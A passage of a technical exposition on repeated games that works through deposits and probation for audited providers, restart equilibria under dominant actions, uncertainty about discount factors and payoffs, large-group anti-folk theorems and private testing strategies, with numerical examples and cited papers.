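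The simulations support this conclusion. Even at δ = 0.95, which is above the threshold, a provider who cheated at random half the time earned 5.1% more than an honest one.

### Refilling the deposit

Qazi avoids the shrinking deposit by barring a provider from working after a penalty until the deposit is back at its original level. In the example, every active period then begins with a deposit of 24, so cheating once always loses 0.2 and honesty is a PPE at every δ.

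The general condition also allows for threats to future rewards. A failed audit costs the provider a penalty λS now, where λ is the share taken, and a loss of Φ in continuation value from the next period. Qazi's deterrence ratio Γ is the largest value of Δ_d(x)/ε_d(x), where Δ_d(x) is the gain from a way of cheating d under conditions x, such as the current demand or the state of the provider's hardware, and ε_d(x) is the resulting rise in the probability of failing. Compliance is optimal after every history if and only if

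λS + δ min Φ ≥ Γ,

where the minimum is over the provider's possible reputations. In the example, Γ is 1/0.1 = 10 and the penalty is 12.

Because Γ is a maximum, the penalty must deter cheating when the saving is largest, not just on average. If the saving were 1 on most days but 1.5 on days of high demand, Γ would be 15, and a provider facing a penalty of 12 would cheat on those days.

If λS is at least Γ, the penalty alone makes compliance optimal at every δ. This is the same condition as in the one-period test, but because the deposit is refilled, a condition that holds in one period holds in all of them. Future payoffs can't overturn this result as long as failing an audit never improves the provider's prospects, which Qazi ensures by paying providers on probation no more than those in good standing.

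With a smaller deposit, patience matters again. Suppose the deposit is 16, so the penalty is 8, which is 2 less than Γ. The network pays a provider 4 less per period during probation, and the provider returns to good standing after passing one audit period. Failing therefore costs the provider 4 in the next period, so compliance requires 4δ ≥ 2, or δ of at least 0.5.

A longer probation can weaken the incentive to comply. Let δ = 0.6, assume no false alarms, and suppose a provider has to pass three periods in a row, all at the lower reward, to regain good standing. A provider in good standing who fails loses 4 in each of the next three periods, a loss worth 4.7 today, which is more than the 2 required. A provider who has just entered probation is already on the lower reward, so failing again only delays its return by one period. That loss is worth 0.86 today, which is less than 2, so the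 provider would cheat.

Again, checking only the equilibrium path would miss the weak point, which comes after a failure. Qazi's proof applies the one-shot test at every reputation level. The conditions x are drawn afresh each period, so past actions change only reputation, and a finite number of comparisons covers every history. Qazi also shows that a single probation level is the cheapest design for the network.

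In one of Qazi's examples, members of a wireless network confirm each other's locations. The deterrence ratio is 20 and the maximum deposit is 10. Even if the network takes the whole deposit, the threat of lower rewards must supply another 10, which requires a reward gap of about 10.5 at δ = 0.95. Rewards during probation must also be at least 13.5, because probation doesn't deter a provider who would rather leave.

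Refilling assumes that providers can replace their deposits immediately. If they can't, they have to leave, and the network may lose honest providers after false alarms. A provider on probation might also return under a new identity, so Qazi requires re-entry to cost at least as much as a clean record is worth.

The deterrence ratio may be hard to keep low for AI services. Qazi warns that as cheaper substitutes become harder to distinguish from the promised model, ε_d approaches zero and Γ grows without limit. This problem doesn't arise where outputs can be repeated exactly, because any change in the output then reveals the substitution.

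### Deposits that grow with cooperation

In *Refundable Deposits*, by Salizzoni and colleagues, the state is instead a deposit that grows while players cooperate, and they get it back only if they keep cooperating to the end. The stage game doesn't change, so defection is still dominant in that game, but the deposits support cooperation even when players know which period is the last.

Suppose the partners in the original prisoner's dilemma meet twice and see each other's actions. After cooperating in the first period, each pays a deposit of 1.2 to an intermediary. In the second period, defecting earns 3 instead of 2 but forfeits the deposit, so cooperating is better by 0.2. If either partner defects or refuses to pay in the first period, both defect in the second.

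With δ = 0.95, a partner who cooperates and pays gets 2 − 1.2 + 0.95 × 3.2 = 3.84 in total, while one who defects immediately gets 3. The deposit earns no interest, so it costs each partner 0.06. The deposit must be at least 1, the gain from defecting in the last period, however patient the partners are.

Salizzoni and colleagues prove that if the threat of permanent return to a stage-game equilibrium supports a path of play with some margin in the infinitely repeated game, deposits can support the same path, given enough periods. In the proof, they check one-shot deviations on and off the path, including those in which a player cooperates but withholds a payment. For most of the prisoner's dilemmas they take from earlier studies, two or three periods are enough. The intermediary has to see what the players did and stick to the refund rule. They leave to future work the case of noisy signals,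 where a false alarm could cost a cooperative player the whole deposit.

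## When cooperation is dominant but not the only equilibrium

If cooperation is dominant and the stage game never changes, always cooperating is a PPE at every δ. Patient players can have other equilibria, including some in which they defect and everyone is worse off.

### An equilibrium that begins with defection

Suppose two partners see each other's actions and have these payoffs:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
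|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 | 0 |
| Defect | 2 | −1 |

Cooperating gives 1 more than defecting in both columns, and joint cooperation gives both partners the highest payoff in the table. Suppose both follow a restart strategy in which they defect in the first period and cooperate forever after. If either cooperates in the first period, they start again, and they repeat this until both defect in the same period.

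At the start, this is worth

v = −(1−δ) + 3δ = 4δ − 1.

If a partner instead cooperates in the first period, they get 0 today and face the same start tomorrow, which is worth δv. Defecting is at least as good if v ≥ δv, which holds when v ≥ 0, that is, when δ ≥ 1/4. Once cooperation has begun, nothing triggers a restart, so a partner who defects loses 1 and doesn't affect later play. By the one-shot deviation principle, the restart strategy is a PPE exactly when δ ≥ 1/4.

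More patient partners can sustain worse equilibria. With δ = 0.9, they could require up to 13 periods of joint defection before cooperating, and requiring all 13 lowers the value from 2.6 to 0.02. For any δ above about 0.77, there is also a PPE in which they defect in two of every three periods forever, restarting the cycle whenever someone cooperates in a period meant for defection.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, use a similar game to show why both partners should share the punishment. In their game, joint cooperation gives each player 1 and joint defection gives each −1, while a lone defector gets −2 and a lone cooperator 0. If only one partner defects to punish the other, the punisher suffers more than the victim. The punisher must therefore be threatened with something worse, and that threat needs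 a still worse one to back it up. With discounting, threats can't keep getting worse, so Fudenberg and Maskin have both players defect for a fixed number of periods and restart the count after any deviation. They use this method to prove that two sufficiently patient players can reach any feasible payoffs above their minmax payoffs.

The restart strategy is also what Abreu (1988), in *On the Theory of Infinitely Repeated Games with Discounting*, calls a simple strategy profile. Such a profile consists of one initial path and a punishment path for each player, and a deviation from a punishment leads to another punishment.

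### How impatient the players have to be

Suppose an equilibrium tells a player to take some other action than the dominant one. Switching to the dominant action for one period raises today's payoff by at least the dominance margin d, which is worth (1−δ)d. Only a worse continuation can deter the switch. If R is the gap between the highest and lowest continuation values the player could have, the switch costs at most δR. The equilibrium therefore requires

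(1−δ)d ≤ δR, or δ ≥ d/(d+R).

When δ is below d/(d+R), the players take only their dominant actions, after every public history and whatever the signals are.

In the example, d is 1 and the highest possible continuation value is 3. The lowest stage payoff is −1, but a partner who always cooperates gets at least 0 in every period, so no equilibrium can give a partner less than 0. The floor is therefore the minmax payoff of 0, which makes R equal to 3 and the bound 1/4. The restart strategy starts to work at 1/4, so no better bound is possible for this game. Using −1 as the floor would give a weaker bound of 1/5.

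In Fudenberg and Maskin's game, continuation values lie between 0 and 1, so the bound on δ is 1/2. Defecting once and then cooperating is worth 2δ − 1 in this game, so the restart strategy also works when δ ≥ 1/2.

The bound also applies when the dominant action is defection. In the original partnership, it is again 1/4, and below that value always defecting is a best response to any strategy.

Noise in the signals raises the bound. If switching actions changes the probability of any set of signals by at most q, the switch can lower the expected continuation value by at most qR, and the bound becomes d/(d+qR). In the example, the bound rises from 0.25 to 0.77 when q = 0.1.

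### When cooperation is the only equilibrium at every δ

If R is zero, the bound equals 1 and players choose only dominant actions in equilibrium, however patient they are. This happens when the dominant actions give the only feasible payoffs at which everyone gets at least their minmax. Zero-sum games with dominant actions have this property, since nobody can get more than their minmax unless someone else gets less than theirs.

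In the example, joint cooperation gives 3 while the minmax payoff is 0, so each partner has 3 to lose. An enforcer could try to remove the bad equilibria in two ways. One is a fine on every defection, which the enforcer keeps. The other is compensation, which a lone defector pays to the partner who cooperated. The restart strategy is an equilibrium from the following values of δ:

| Payment | Fine | Compensation |
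|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.57 | Never |

A fine of F makes defecting more costly, but a partner who cooperates against a defector still gets 0. The threshold for δ is (1+F)/(4+F), which is below 1 for any fine. With δ = 0.9, the fine would have to exceed 26 to raise the threshold above δ.

Compensation works better because it raises the minmax payoff. With a payment of 3, a cooperator gets 3 whatever the other partner does, so the other partner can no longer threaten to lower that payoff. Together they can earn at most 6, so neither can reward the other with more than 3 without accepting less than 3. Joint cooperation is therefore the only PPE at every δ.

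The contracts that Tewolde and colleagues studied pay compensation of this kind. In the original partnership, any payment above 1 makes cooperation dominant, but with a payment of 2 a restart equilibrium still exists whenever δ is at least 1/2. Only payments of 3 or more rule it out for every δ.

### A known last period

If the game has a fixed end date, players also take only their dominant actions in equilibrium. In the last period there is no future, so everyone takes their dominant action after every history. Actions in the period before therefore can't affect what happens in the last one, so everyone takes their dominant action then too. The same reasoning applies back to the first period, at every δ and even without discounting.

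If the partners in the example know that the game ends after 100 periods, they can't begin with a round of defection. They will cooperate in period 100 whatever has happened, so nobody can credibly threaten to punish a partner for cooperating in period 99. They will therefore cooperate in period 99 too, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier period.

The argument requires only that each player gets the same payoff in every equilibrium of the stage game. *Emergence of Locally Suboptimal Behavior in Finitely Repeated Games* (Yang and Rinard, 2023) gives a two-round example where payoffs differ between equilibria. One player accepts 2 in the first round instead of 3, because taking the 3 would move the second round from an equilibrium where that player gets 3 to one where they get 1. This can't happen when every player has a strictly dominant action, because the stage game then has only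 one equilibrium.

The argument also requires the threats to be credible. Dall'Ara shows that a finite game with a unique stage-game equilibrium can still have Nash equilibria with other actions in early rounds, if a player's minmax payoff is below the equilibrium payoff. Suppose the partners in the example meet twice. They plan to defect in the first period and cooperate in the second, unless someone cooperated in the first, in which case both defect. Following the plan yields −1 + 3δ in total, while cooperating at once yields at most 0, so the plan is a Nash equilibrium if δ is at least 1/3. It isn't a PPE, because neither partner would want to carry out the threat to defect in the last period.

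This result can fail if the players slightly doubt each other's rationality. Fudenberg and Maskin prove that if each of two players gives some small probability to the other being irrational in a suitable way, a long finitely repeated game can have nearly any of the equilibrium payoffs that patient players could reach in an infinitely repeated one. These include payoffs far below those of joint cooperation.

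### Large groups

The example extends to n players if each gets 3 times the fraction of the others who cooperate, minus 1 if they defect. When everyone sees every action, the restart strategy works for any n if δ ≥ 1/4. Group size matters only if players see noisy or incomplete signals that one player's action hardly affects.

Pai, Roth and Ullman (2018), in *An Anti-Folk Theorem for Large Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, measure this effect with differential privacy, a concept that computer scientists use to protect individuals' data. A signal is (ε, γ)-differentially private if one player's change of action multiplies the probability of any event by at most e^ε, give or take γ. With payoffs on a scale from 0 to 1, they prove that after every public history of a PPE, no player could gain more than

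η = δ/(1−δ) × (ε+γ)

in that period by switching to another action. The proof compares a one-period gain with the largest possible loss of continuation value, as in the bound above. If η is smaller than the dominance margin, only dominant actions remain.

Suppose the public signal reveals the actions of ten players chosen at random each period, and players learn nothing more from their own earnings. One player's action affects the signal only if that player is among the ten, so ε is 0 and γ is 10/n. With δ = 0.99, η is 990/n. The margin of 1 is a quarter of the payoff range, so everyone always cooperates in any group of more than 3,960 players.

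If defecting brought each player 1 more instead of 1 less, the same calculation would show that everyone always defects, even though they would all prefer joint cooperation. Pai and colleagues conclude that their theorem rules out equilibria worse than those of the stage game, but also the cooperative ones that people usually hope for from repetition. They show, for example, that firms in a large market can't collude if they see only a price that also depends on random demand.

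The key assumption in *Repeated Games with Many Players* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2026) is that each player sometimes acts by mistake, independently of the others. Without mistakes, a single yes-or-no signal showing whether anybody defected could support cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma of any size. But if 1,000 players each defect by mistake 1% of the time, somebody defects in practically every period, so the signal reveals almost nothing about any particular player.

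Sugaya and Wolitzky measure the signal by its channel capacity C, the most information it can convey about the players' individual outcomes in one period. For N players, they prove that the average gain from switching to a better action in the stage game is at most a constant times

√( δ/(1−δ) × C/N ).

The average is over all players and periods, and the constant depends on the payoff range and the rate of mistakes. Like the general bound on patience and monitoring, this result applies to every Nash equilibrium. When each player has a dominant action, it limits how often players can choose anything else. But the guarantee is weak for groups of ordinary size. With δ = 0.99, a yes-or-no signal, mistakes 10% of the time and a payoff range of 4, the group needs about 14 million members before the bound ensures that players choose other actions less than 10% of the time on average.

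Large groups can still cooperate if the available information grows with the group, as it does on a platform that rates each seller separately. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention a Quebec cartel of more than 7,000 maple syrup producers that checks its members' sales and penalises offenders individually. They also extend their partial converse for separate signals to large groups. This extension doesn't restore the bad equilibria in the example, because it covers only payoffs better than those of stage-game equilibria, and the example's stage-game equilibrium is already the best outcome.

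The restart strategy is particularly hard to sustain in a large group because it punishes everyone for one player's deviation. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that when players make independent mistakes, collective punishments have almost no effect unless 1/(1−δ) grows roughly exponentially with the number of players. For the same reason, it is hard to sustain cooperation through price wars when defection is dominant.

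### Records that players can erase

*Community Enforcement with Endogenous Records* (Pei, 2024) studies large populations whose members meet new partners every period. Partners see each other's records, which consist of signals from past encounters, but players can erase a signal before anyone else sees it. This resembles an online market where sellers bribe or threaten customers to remove bad reviews.

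Pei proves that a player with a strictly dominant action and a long enough expected life takes that action almost all the time in every equilibrium. The theorem assumes that the other players' actions don't determine which signals are possible. Under these conditions, players almost always defect in a prisoner's dilemma and almost always cooperate in this section's example.

The reason is that a player's continuation value can never fall when a new signal arrives, since the player could erase it. Taking another action than the dominant one costs at least d today, so it must raise the expected continuation value by at least d(1−δ)/δ. The total rise over a lifetime can't exceed R, so a player can do this at most

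Rδ/((1−δ)d)

times on average. With d = 1, R = 3 and δ = 0.9, that is 27 times. If players live for 1,000 periods on average, they take their dominant action more than 97% of the time.

Pei holds the players' time preference fixed as their lives get longer. If the players also became increasingly patient, the limit of 27 would rise. In most models of this kind, only the product of time preference and survival probability matters, but here the two have different effects.

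Players with lives of intermediate length can sustain some cooperation in a prisoner's dilemma where defecting gains more against a cooperator than against a defector. Pei constructs an equilibrium in which players who have cooperated at least once become seniors and always defect. Juniors cooperate with seniors and randomise when they meet each other. If lives are too short, the benefit of becoming a senior doesn't make up for the loss from cooperating. If they are too long, too few juniors remain to reward the seniors. Cooperation therefore rises and then falls as lives get longer.

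In the original partnership, defecting gains 1 whether the partner cooperates or defects. Pei shows that when records depend only on a player's own actions, no cooperative equilibrium of such a game survives small private variations in payoffs.

### Whether players would choose a bad equilibrium

One might object that nobody would play the restart strategy, because always cooperating is simpler, gives both partners more and doesn't require them to agree on a punishment. If they could talk before the first period, they would have good reason to skip the defection.

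The objection is persuasive as a prediction about two new partners who can talk. But the restart strategy is still an equilibrium, so someone who joins a group where everyone follows it does better to defect once than to insist on cooperating.

A player doesn't even have to be sure that the other will follow it. Suppose a partner believes that the other is playing the restart strategy with probability p and always cooperating otherwise, and will find out which after the first period. Defecting first loses 1−δ if the other always cooperates. If the other is playing the restart strategy, it gains (1−δ)(4δ−1) by avoiding a restart. Defecting is therefore better if

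p > 1/(4δ).

With δ = 0.9, a probability of 28% is enough. In a single period, no belief about the other partner could make defecting worthwhile.

Theorists have tried to formalize this objection as renegotiation-proofness. One version rules out any equilibrium in which one continuation is worse for everyone than another, because the players would agree to switch. The restart strategy fails this test because its start is worth 4δ − 1 to each partner, which is less than the 3 its second phase is worth. But grim trigger in the original partnership also fails, because both partners would rather return to cooperating than defect forever. Using this test to dismiss the bad equilibrium therefore means giving up grim trigger as an explanation of cooperation in the original partnership.

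How much the bad equilibrium matters depends on the purpose of the analysis. It is reasonable to predict that two sensible partners will cooperate, but someone who designs rules for strangers and has to guarantee cooperation needs to exclude the other equilibria, for example by compensating players who cooperate when the other player defects.

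## When the discount factor or the payoffs are not known exactly

If δ is the chance that a relationship lasts another period, the players may have only a vague idea of it. This doesn't matter when they repeat a dominant action, which is an equilibrium at every δ. Other strategies in the earlier cases are equilibria only within certain ranges:

| Strategy | Equilibrium when δ is |
|---|---|
| Grim trigger in the noisy partnership | At least 0.909 |
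| Defecting for 15 periods after a bad signal in the noisy partnership | At least 0.947 |
| Cooperating after a good signal and defecting after a bad one, in Levin's game | Between 0.71 and 0.87 |

### Equilibria for all patient players

Cavounidis and colleagues call a strategy profile a Blackwell PPE if it is a PPE at every δ above some threshold. The players' discount factors can differ, as long as they all exceed the threshold. The name refers to David Blackwell, who proposed the same criterion for dynamic programming in 1962. The concept suits players such as firms or political parties, whose members may disagree about how much the future matters, because all members who are patient enough will support the same strategy.

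Grim trigger and the 15-period punishment are both Blackwell PPE, but their payoffs depend on δ. The 15-period punishment gives each partner a payoff of 0.99 at δ = 0.95 and about 0.8 when δ is close to 1. The payoff is lower in the second case because very patient partners care about the long-run average, and they cooperate for ten periods on average between punishments of 15.

The strategy in Levin's game is not a Blackwell PPE, because very patient players would rather cooperate after a bad signal. A public lottery can fix this if, after each period, it restarts play with probability 0.15, so that the players ignore the past and begin again by cooperating. Today's signal then affects later play only with probability 0.85, so the incentives at δ are those of the original strategy at 0.85δ. This effective discount factor never exceeds 0.87, and it is high enough whenever δ is at least about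 0.84. Cavounidis and colleagues prove that such restarts can turn any PPE that holds over a small range of discount factors into a Blackwell PPE.

### Why randomising requires an exact discount factor

In the noisy partnership, partners who receive equal payoffs can get at most 1 each in a pure-strategy equilibrium. If they can randomise, the best equal payoff for very patient partners rises to (7−√15)/3, or about 1.04. Randomising helps because a defection hardly changes the signal when the other partner cooperates, but changes it a great deal when the other defects. So if each partner occasionally defects, the other's defections are easier to detect.

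Suppose each partner defects with probability x. Cooperating then pays 2 − 3x today, and defecting pays 1 more. Defecting also raises the chance of a bad signal by 0.1 + 0.6x, while a partner who cooperates faces a bad signal with probability 0.1 + 0.1x. By the same false-alarm calculation as before, each partner gets

v = 2 − 3x − (0.1 + 0.1x)/(0.1 + 0.6x).

With x = 0 this is 1. The best choice is x = (√15−3)/18, or about 4.8%. Defecting this often directly lowers each partner's payoff by 0.15, but it reduces the loss from false alarms from 1 to 0.81.

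The partners will randomise only if cooperating and defecting are worth exactly the same to them. If they punish by switching to permanent defection, a lottery has to trigger the switch after 39% of bad signals when δ = 0.95, and after 7.5% when δ = 0.99. If they use the 39% lottery but δ is really 0.96, cooperating is strictly better, so neither partner will choose to defect. If δ is 0.94, defecting is strictly better.

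No other arrangement avoids this problem. Let d_0 be the difference between what the two actions pay today, and let d_t be the resulting difference in the player's expected payoff t periods later. The player is indifferent if

d_0 + δd_1 + δ²d_2 + … = 0.

The differences depend on the strategies but not on δ. If the equation holds throughout an interval of discount factors, however small, every difference must be zero, just as a polynomial that equals zero throughout an interval has only zero coefficients. In particular, d_0 must be zero, so players in a Blackwell equilibrium can randomise only between actions that give them the same payoff today. Cavounidis and colleagues call this property myopic indifference.

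A strictly dominant action always gives a higher payoff today than any other action, so in a Blackwell equilibrium a player never randomises between it and another action. In the noisy partnership each partner has only two actions, one of them dominant, so neither ever randomises and the best equal payoff is 1 again. Not knowing δ exactly therefore lowers this payoff by about 0.04 for each partner.

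### How the type of monitoring matters

With perfect monitoring, the restriction on randomising affects only the punishments. Cavounidis and colleagues illustrate this with a game in which player 1 chooses T or B and player 2 chooses L, M or R:

| Player 2's action | Player 1's payoff from T | Player 1's payoff from B | Player 2's payoff against T | Player 2's payoff against B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
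| L | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| R | 0 | 1 | 3 | 1 |

Player 2 can hold player 1's payoff to 1/2 by choosing L and R with equal probability. But R is dominant for player 2, who would need compensation later for choosing L, and the right amount depends on δ. L and M always give player 2 the same payoff, so player 2 can randomise between them at any δ. Choosing L with probability 3/4 and M with probability 1/4 holds player 1's payoff to 3/4. Without randomising, player 2 can't push it below 1.

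The folk theorem for Blackwell equilibria replaces the ordinary minmax payoff, here 1/2, with the modified minmax, here 3/4. If the set of feasible payoffs above the modified minmax has full dimension, sufficiently patient players can reach any payoff in that set in a Blackwell equilibrium. To show that punishments that work at one δ still work at higher ones, the proof uses the fact that the value of a fixed sequence of payoffs at a higher δ is a weighted average of its continuation values at a lower δ. If all of those continuation values lie between two bounds, the value at the higher δ does too.

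A player may well know their own discount factor but not the other players'. In an earlier version of the paper (2022), Cavounidis and colleagues show that this knowledge is enough to restore the ordinary folk theorem if players have a public lottery and can announce their discount factors after every round. The equilibrium gives players a reason to tell the truth and uses their announcements to calculate the compensation for randomising.

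The restriction is tighter with imperfect public monitoring and no public lottery. For almost all payoffs and signal probabilities, a Blackwell PPE must then prescribe, after each history, either actions without randomisation or a Nash equilibrium of the stage game.

Suppose one player randomises between two actions that give the same payoff today, and somebody could gain today by deviating. To deter that deviation, later play must depend on the signal. But the two actions usually produce different signal probabilities, so they lead to different expected payoffs in some later period. The player is then not indifferent between them at every δ, except by an exact coincidence in the signal probabilities. With perfect monitoring, everyone can see which of the two actions the player chose and ignore it while still punishing other deviations, but noisy signals make this impossible. If the prescribed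 actions are a stage-game equilibrium, nobody needs deterring, so later play need not depend on the signal.

A folk theorem still holds for imperfect public monitoring, but it guarantees only payoffs above a higher floor, which for each player is the lower of their minmax payoff when the others don't randomise and their worst stage-game equilibrium payoff. The signals must satisfy pairwise full rank at every pure action profile. There must also be an action profile and a set of signals that becomes less likely whenever one player deviates from that profile. The players use these signals in place of a lottery to decide when to restart.

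The strongest result applies when each player sees only a private signal, the signals are independent of each other given the actions, and every signal is always possible. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is then the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome. If nobody randomises, a player's own signal contains no information about what the other player saw, or about what the other will do next. The player would respond differently to different signals only if indifferent between the responses, but one of the two actions always gives a higher payoff today. By the same theorem, if cooperation is the dominant action, permanent cooperation is the only outcome, so restart strategies that begin with defection are no longer equilibria.

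### Small errors in the payoffs

Players may also be slightly unsure of the payoffs. *Robustness to Incomplete Information in Repeated Games* (Chassang and Takahashi, 2009) considers games in which, with probability at least 1−ε in each period, every player knows that their own payoffs are within d of those in the table. Otherwise the payoffs can be very different, and the players may have different information about them. These shocks are independent across periods. A PPE is strongly robust if, for some positive d, every such game with a small enough ε has a PPE in which, after every public history, the players almost always take the actions that the original PPE prescribes.

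The one-shot deviation principle has a counterpart for strong robustness. At each history, adding the continuation values to the stage payoffs gives a one-period game. A PPE is strongly robust if and only if the prescribed actions are robust in every one of these games, with the same positive d in all of them.

With two players, two actions each, and a strategy with finitely many states, the prescribed actions must be strictly risk-dominant in each one-period game. If both players are in the same position, this means each prefers the prescribed action even when the other is equally likely to choose either action.

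Grim trigger can fail this test. In the original partnership with perfect monitoring, it is an equilibrium when δ is at least 1/3 but strongly robust only when δ exceeds 1/2. At δ = 0.4, the one-period game in the cooperative state is:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | −0.6 |
| Defect | 1.8 | 0 |

Cooperating gains 0.2 if the other partner cooperates and loses 0.6 if the other defects, so a partner who thinks both are equally likely will defect.

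Chassang and Takahashi show that a rare temptation can prevent cooperation when the partners don't know the payoffs exactly. Suppose each period has a random number from 1 to 1,000, and at 1,000 the first partner has an overwhelming reason to defect. The first partner sees the number. The second sees either the number or the number minus one, with equal probability. If the second partner sees 999, the true number is equally likely to be 999 or 1,000, so the first partner defects with a probability of at least one half, and the second defects too. A first partner who sees 999 therefore expects the second to defect with a probability of at least one half, and also defects. The same reasoning applies at 998 and every lower number, so the partners never cooperate, even though the temptation arises in only one period out of 1,000.

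This can't happen when cooperation is dominant and the partners cooperate after every history. In the modified partnership, a second partner who sees 999 still does better by cooperating, however likely the first is to defect. If every payoff is off by at most d, the difference between any two changes by at most 2d, so a margin of 1 stays positive as long as d is below 0.5. The discount factor doesn't matter, because the continuation values cancel. Permanent defection in the original partnership is robust for the same reason.

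### Trigger strategies that create a margin

Partners who see each other's actions can make cooperation more robust by punishing only the defector. Under Chassang and Takahashi's selective punishment, a partner who defects alone must then cooperate while the other defects, until a public lottery ends the punishment. If both defect at once, they defect forever. Suppose the punishment continues with probability 0.2 after each period. At δ = 0.4, the one-period game in the cooperative state becomes:

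| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 2 | 0.46 |
| Defect | 1.82 | 0 |

A partner who cooperates against a defector still loses today but gains from the punishment that follows. Cooperation is now dominant in the one-period game, although defection remains dominant in the stage game. With a suitable lottery, selective punishment is strongly robust in this partnership whenever δ exceeds 1/3.

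Grim trigger in the noisy partnership already has this property, because defecting raises the chance of a bad signal more when the other partner defects than when they cooperate. A threat that deters defection against a cooperator therefore deters defection against a defector even more strongly. So for any δ above 10/11, cooperation is dominant in the one-period game and grim trigger is strongly robust. At exactly 10/11 the partners are indifferent, and a small error can make them defect. Tolerant grim trigger has the same weakness if the partners use the smallest punishment probability that deters defection. A slightly higher probability leaves a margin for error but slightly lowers their payoff.

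Sometimes no redesign helps. Suppose a partner who cooperates against a defector gets −5 instead of −1, with perfect monitoring and δ = 0.5. Grim trigger is still an equilibrium, because the ordinary test does not use this payoff. But no future reward is large enough to make a partner accept −5 today, so selective punishment is impossible. Chassang and Takahashi prove that in such cases permanent defection is the only strongly robust equilibrium.

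A folk theorem for strongly robust PPE holds in general games with noisy signals, but it needs more informative signals than the ordinary folk theorem. The signal distributions of all action profiles must be linearly independent, which takes at least four signals when two players have two actions each. Pairwise full rank, the condition in the ordinary theorem, requires only three. The stronger condition is necessary because each player's incentives must hold even when the other player also deviates, so the signals must identify joint deviations too.

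All these results assume that private information about payoffs doesn't last. The shocks can be correlated over time if what players privately know soon becomes public. But if a player may have lasting private reasons to act differently, the others can learn about those reasons from past play, and the player may accept a lower payoff today to influence the others' beliefs. Chassang and Takahashi note that even permanent defection in the prisoner's dilemma may then no longer be an equilibrium.

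## Players who act on what only they know

In a PPE, a player gains nothing from remembering their own past actions, because the others respond only to public signals. Levin points out that this can change once the others use private information too. Suppose the first of two partners plans to defect after a bad signal, but only if they cooperated in the period before. The second partner saw the signal but not the first partner's action, so they have to estimate whether the first will defect. That estimate may depend on the second partner's own past action, because it also affected the signal.

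When players act on what only they know, checking for an equilibrium means examining every private history (everything a player has done and seen) and working out what that player should believe about the others, rather than making just one comparison for each public history.

### Secret tests

Private strategies sometimes achieve much higher payoffs than any PPE. In *Efficiency in Repeated Games Revisited*, Kandori and Obara (2006) construct an equilibrium for repeated prisoner's dilemmas in which each player moves between two private states, and a player's best strategy doesn't depend on which state the other is in.

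A strategy of this kind works in the noisy partnership, where the signal is bad with probability 0.1 if nobody defects, 0.2 if one partner does and 0.9 if both do. Each partner follows these rules:

- In the normal state, defect with a small probability x and otherwise cooperate. Move to the punishing state only after defecting and seeing a bad signal.
- In the punishing state, defect. After a good signal, return to the normal state with probability x.

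The occasional defection is a secret test. A bad signal is strong evidence against the other partner only in a test period, so the tester ignores bad signals in other periods.

Let V_N be a partner's payoff when the other is in the normal state, and V_P when the other is in the punishing state. Defecting against a partner in the normal state gains 1 today but raises the chance of being punished by 0.7x. The two actions are equally good if

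0.7xδ(V_N − V_P) = 1−δ.

The same equation makes a partner indifferent when the other is punishing, since cooperating then costs 1 and raises the chance of forgiveness by 0.7x. Solving for the payoffs gives

V_N = 2 − 3x − 0.2/0.7 and V_P = 0.1/0.7.

| δ | Probability of a test, x | Payoff to each partner |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 0.137 | 1.30 |
| 0.95 | 0.053 | 1.55 |
| 0.99 | 0.009 | 1.69 |

Both actions are always equally good, so every strategy is a best response, including this one. This holds whatever each partner believes about the other's state.

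The best PPE with equal payoffs gives each partner about 1.04, even if they randomise. Private testing does better because of false alarms, which reduce each partner's payoff by 0.1/0.1, or 1, under joint cooperation, but by only 0.2/0.7, or 0.29, if only the test periods count. Partners who use public strategies can't get the full benefit of testing, because they have to respond to a bad signal the same way whether or not one of them was testing. Announcing the tests wouldn't help, since each partner would then defect whenever the other wasn't testing.

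The arrangement works for any δ above about 0.874, but x has to match δ exactly, as in any equilibrium where players randomise between a dominant action and another one.

In *Private Strategy and Efficiency*, Obara (2000) had already found an equilibrium in private strategies that beats the best symmetric PPE of a partnership game with two signals. In an earlier version of their paper, Kandori and Obara (2003) add that private strategies can also improve efficiency when there are enough signals for the folk theorem to hold.

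The advantage depends on what counts as a strategy. A player could randomise once, before the game, by drawing a complete public plan to follow. *Equivalence of public mixed-strategies and private behavior strategies* (2002) shows that if players may do this, restricting them to public plans excludes nothing. But the others don't know which plan the player drew, so they still have to form beliefs about it.

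### Three games that last two periods

Private strategies can matter even in a short game. *Private Strategies in Finitely Repeated Games with Imperfect Public Monitoring* (Mailath, Matthews and Sekiguchi, 2001) gives three examples in which players play a stage game twice, see one public signal in between, and add up their payoffs. In a PPE, second-period play is always a stage-game equilibrium, and if the stage game has only one equilibrium, the players use it in both periods.

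In their first example, two players each choose a number from 1 to 3:

| | Player 2 chooses 1 | Player 2 chooses 2 | Player 2 chooses 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 chooses 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 |
| Player 1 chooses 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 2 |
| Player 1 chooses 3 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |

The only equilibrium is for both to choose at random, which gives each an average payoff of 1. They would do better by avoiding the same number, which the signal lets them do in the second period. The signal correctly rules out one of three possibilities: the numbers were the same, player 2's was one higher, or player 2's was one lower (counting 1 as the number after 3).

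If the signal rules out equal numbers, both players repeat their choices. Each knows that the other is equally likely to choose either of the two remaining numbers, so repeating gives an expected payoff of 1.5, while switching gives at most 1. After either of the other signals, the players move one step in opposite directions, so their numbers again differ. Each player's total is 2.5, compared with 2 in the PPE.

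In the last period, the players therefore play a correlated equilibrium rather than a stage-game equilibrium. Their actions are statistically linked, and each player, knowing only their own part, wants to carry it out. Mailath and colleagues prove that last-period play must be a correlated equilibrium after any signal that can occur in equilibrium. If every player has a strictly dominant action, the only correlated equilibrium is for everyone to take it, because no information about the others could make another action better.

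The second example includes an action that is never a best response in the stage game:

| | W | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 6, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| Middle | 5, 6 | 1, 5 | 11, 0 | 11, 1 |
| Bottom | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 10, 10 | 10, 10 |

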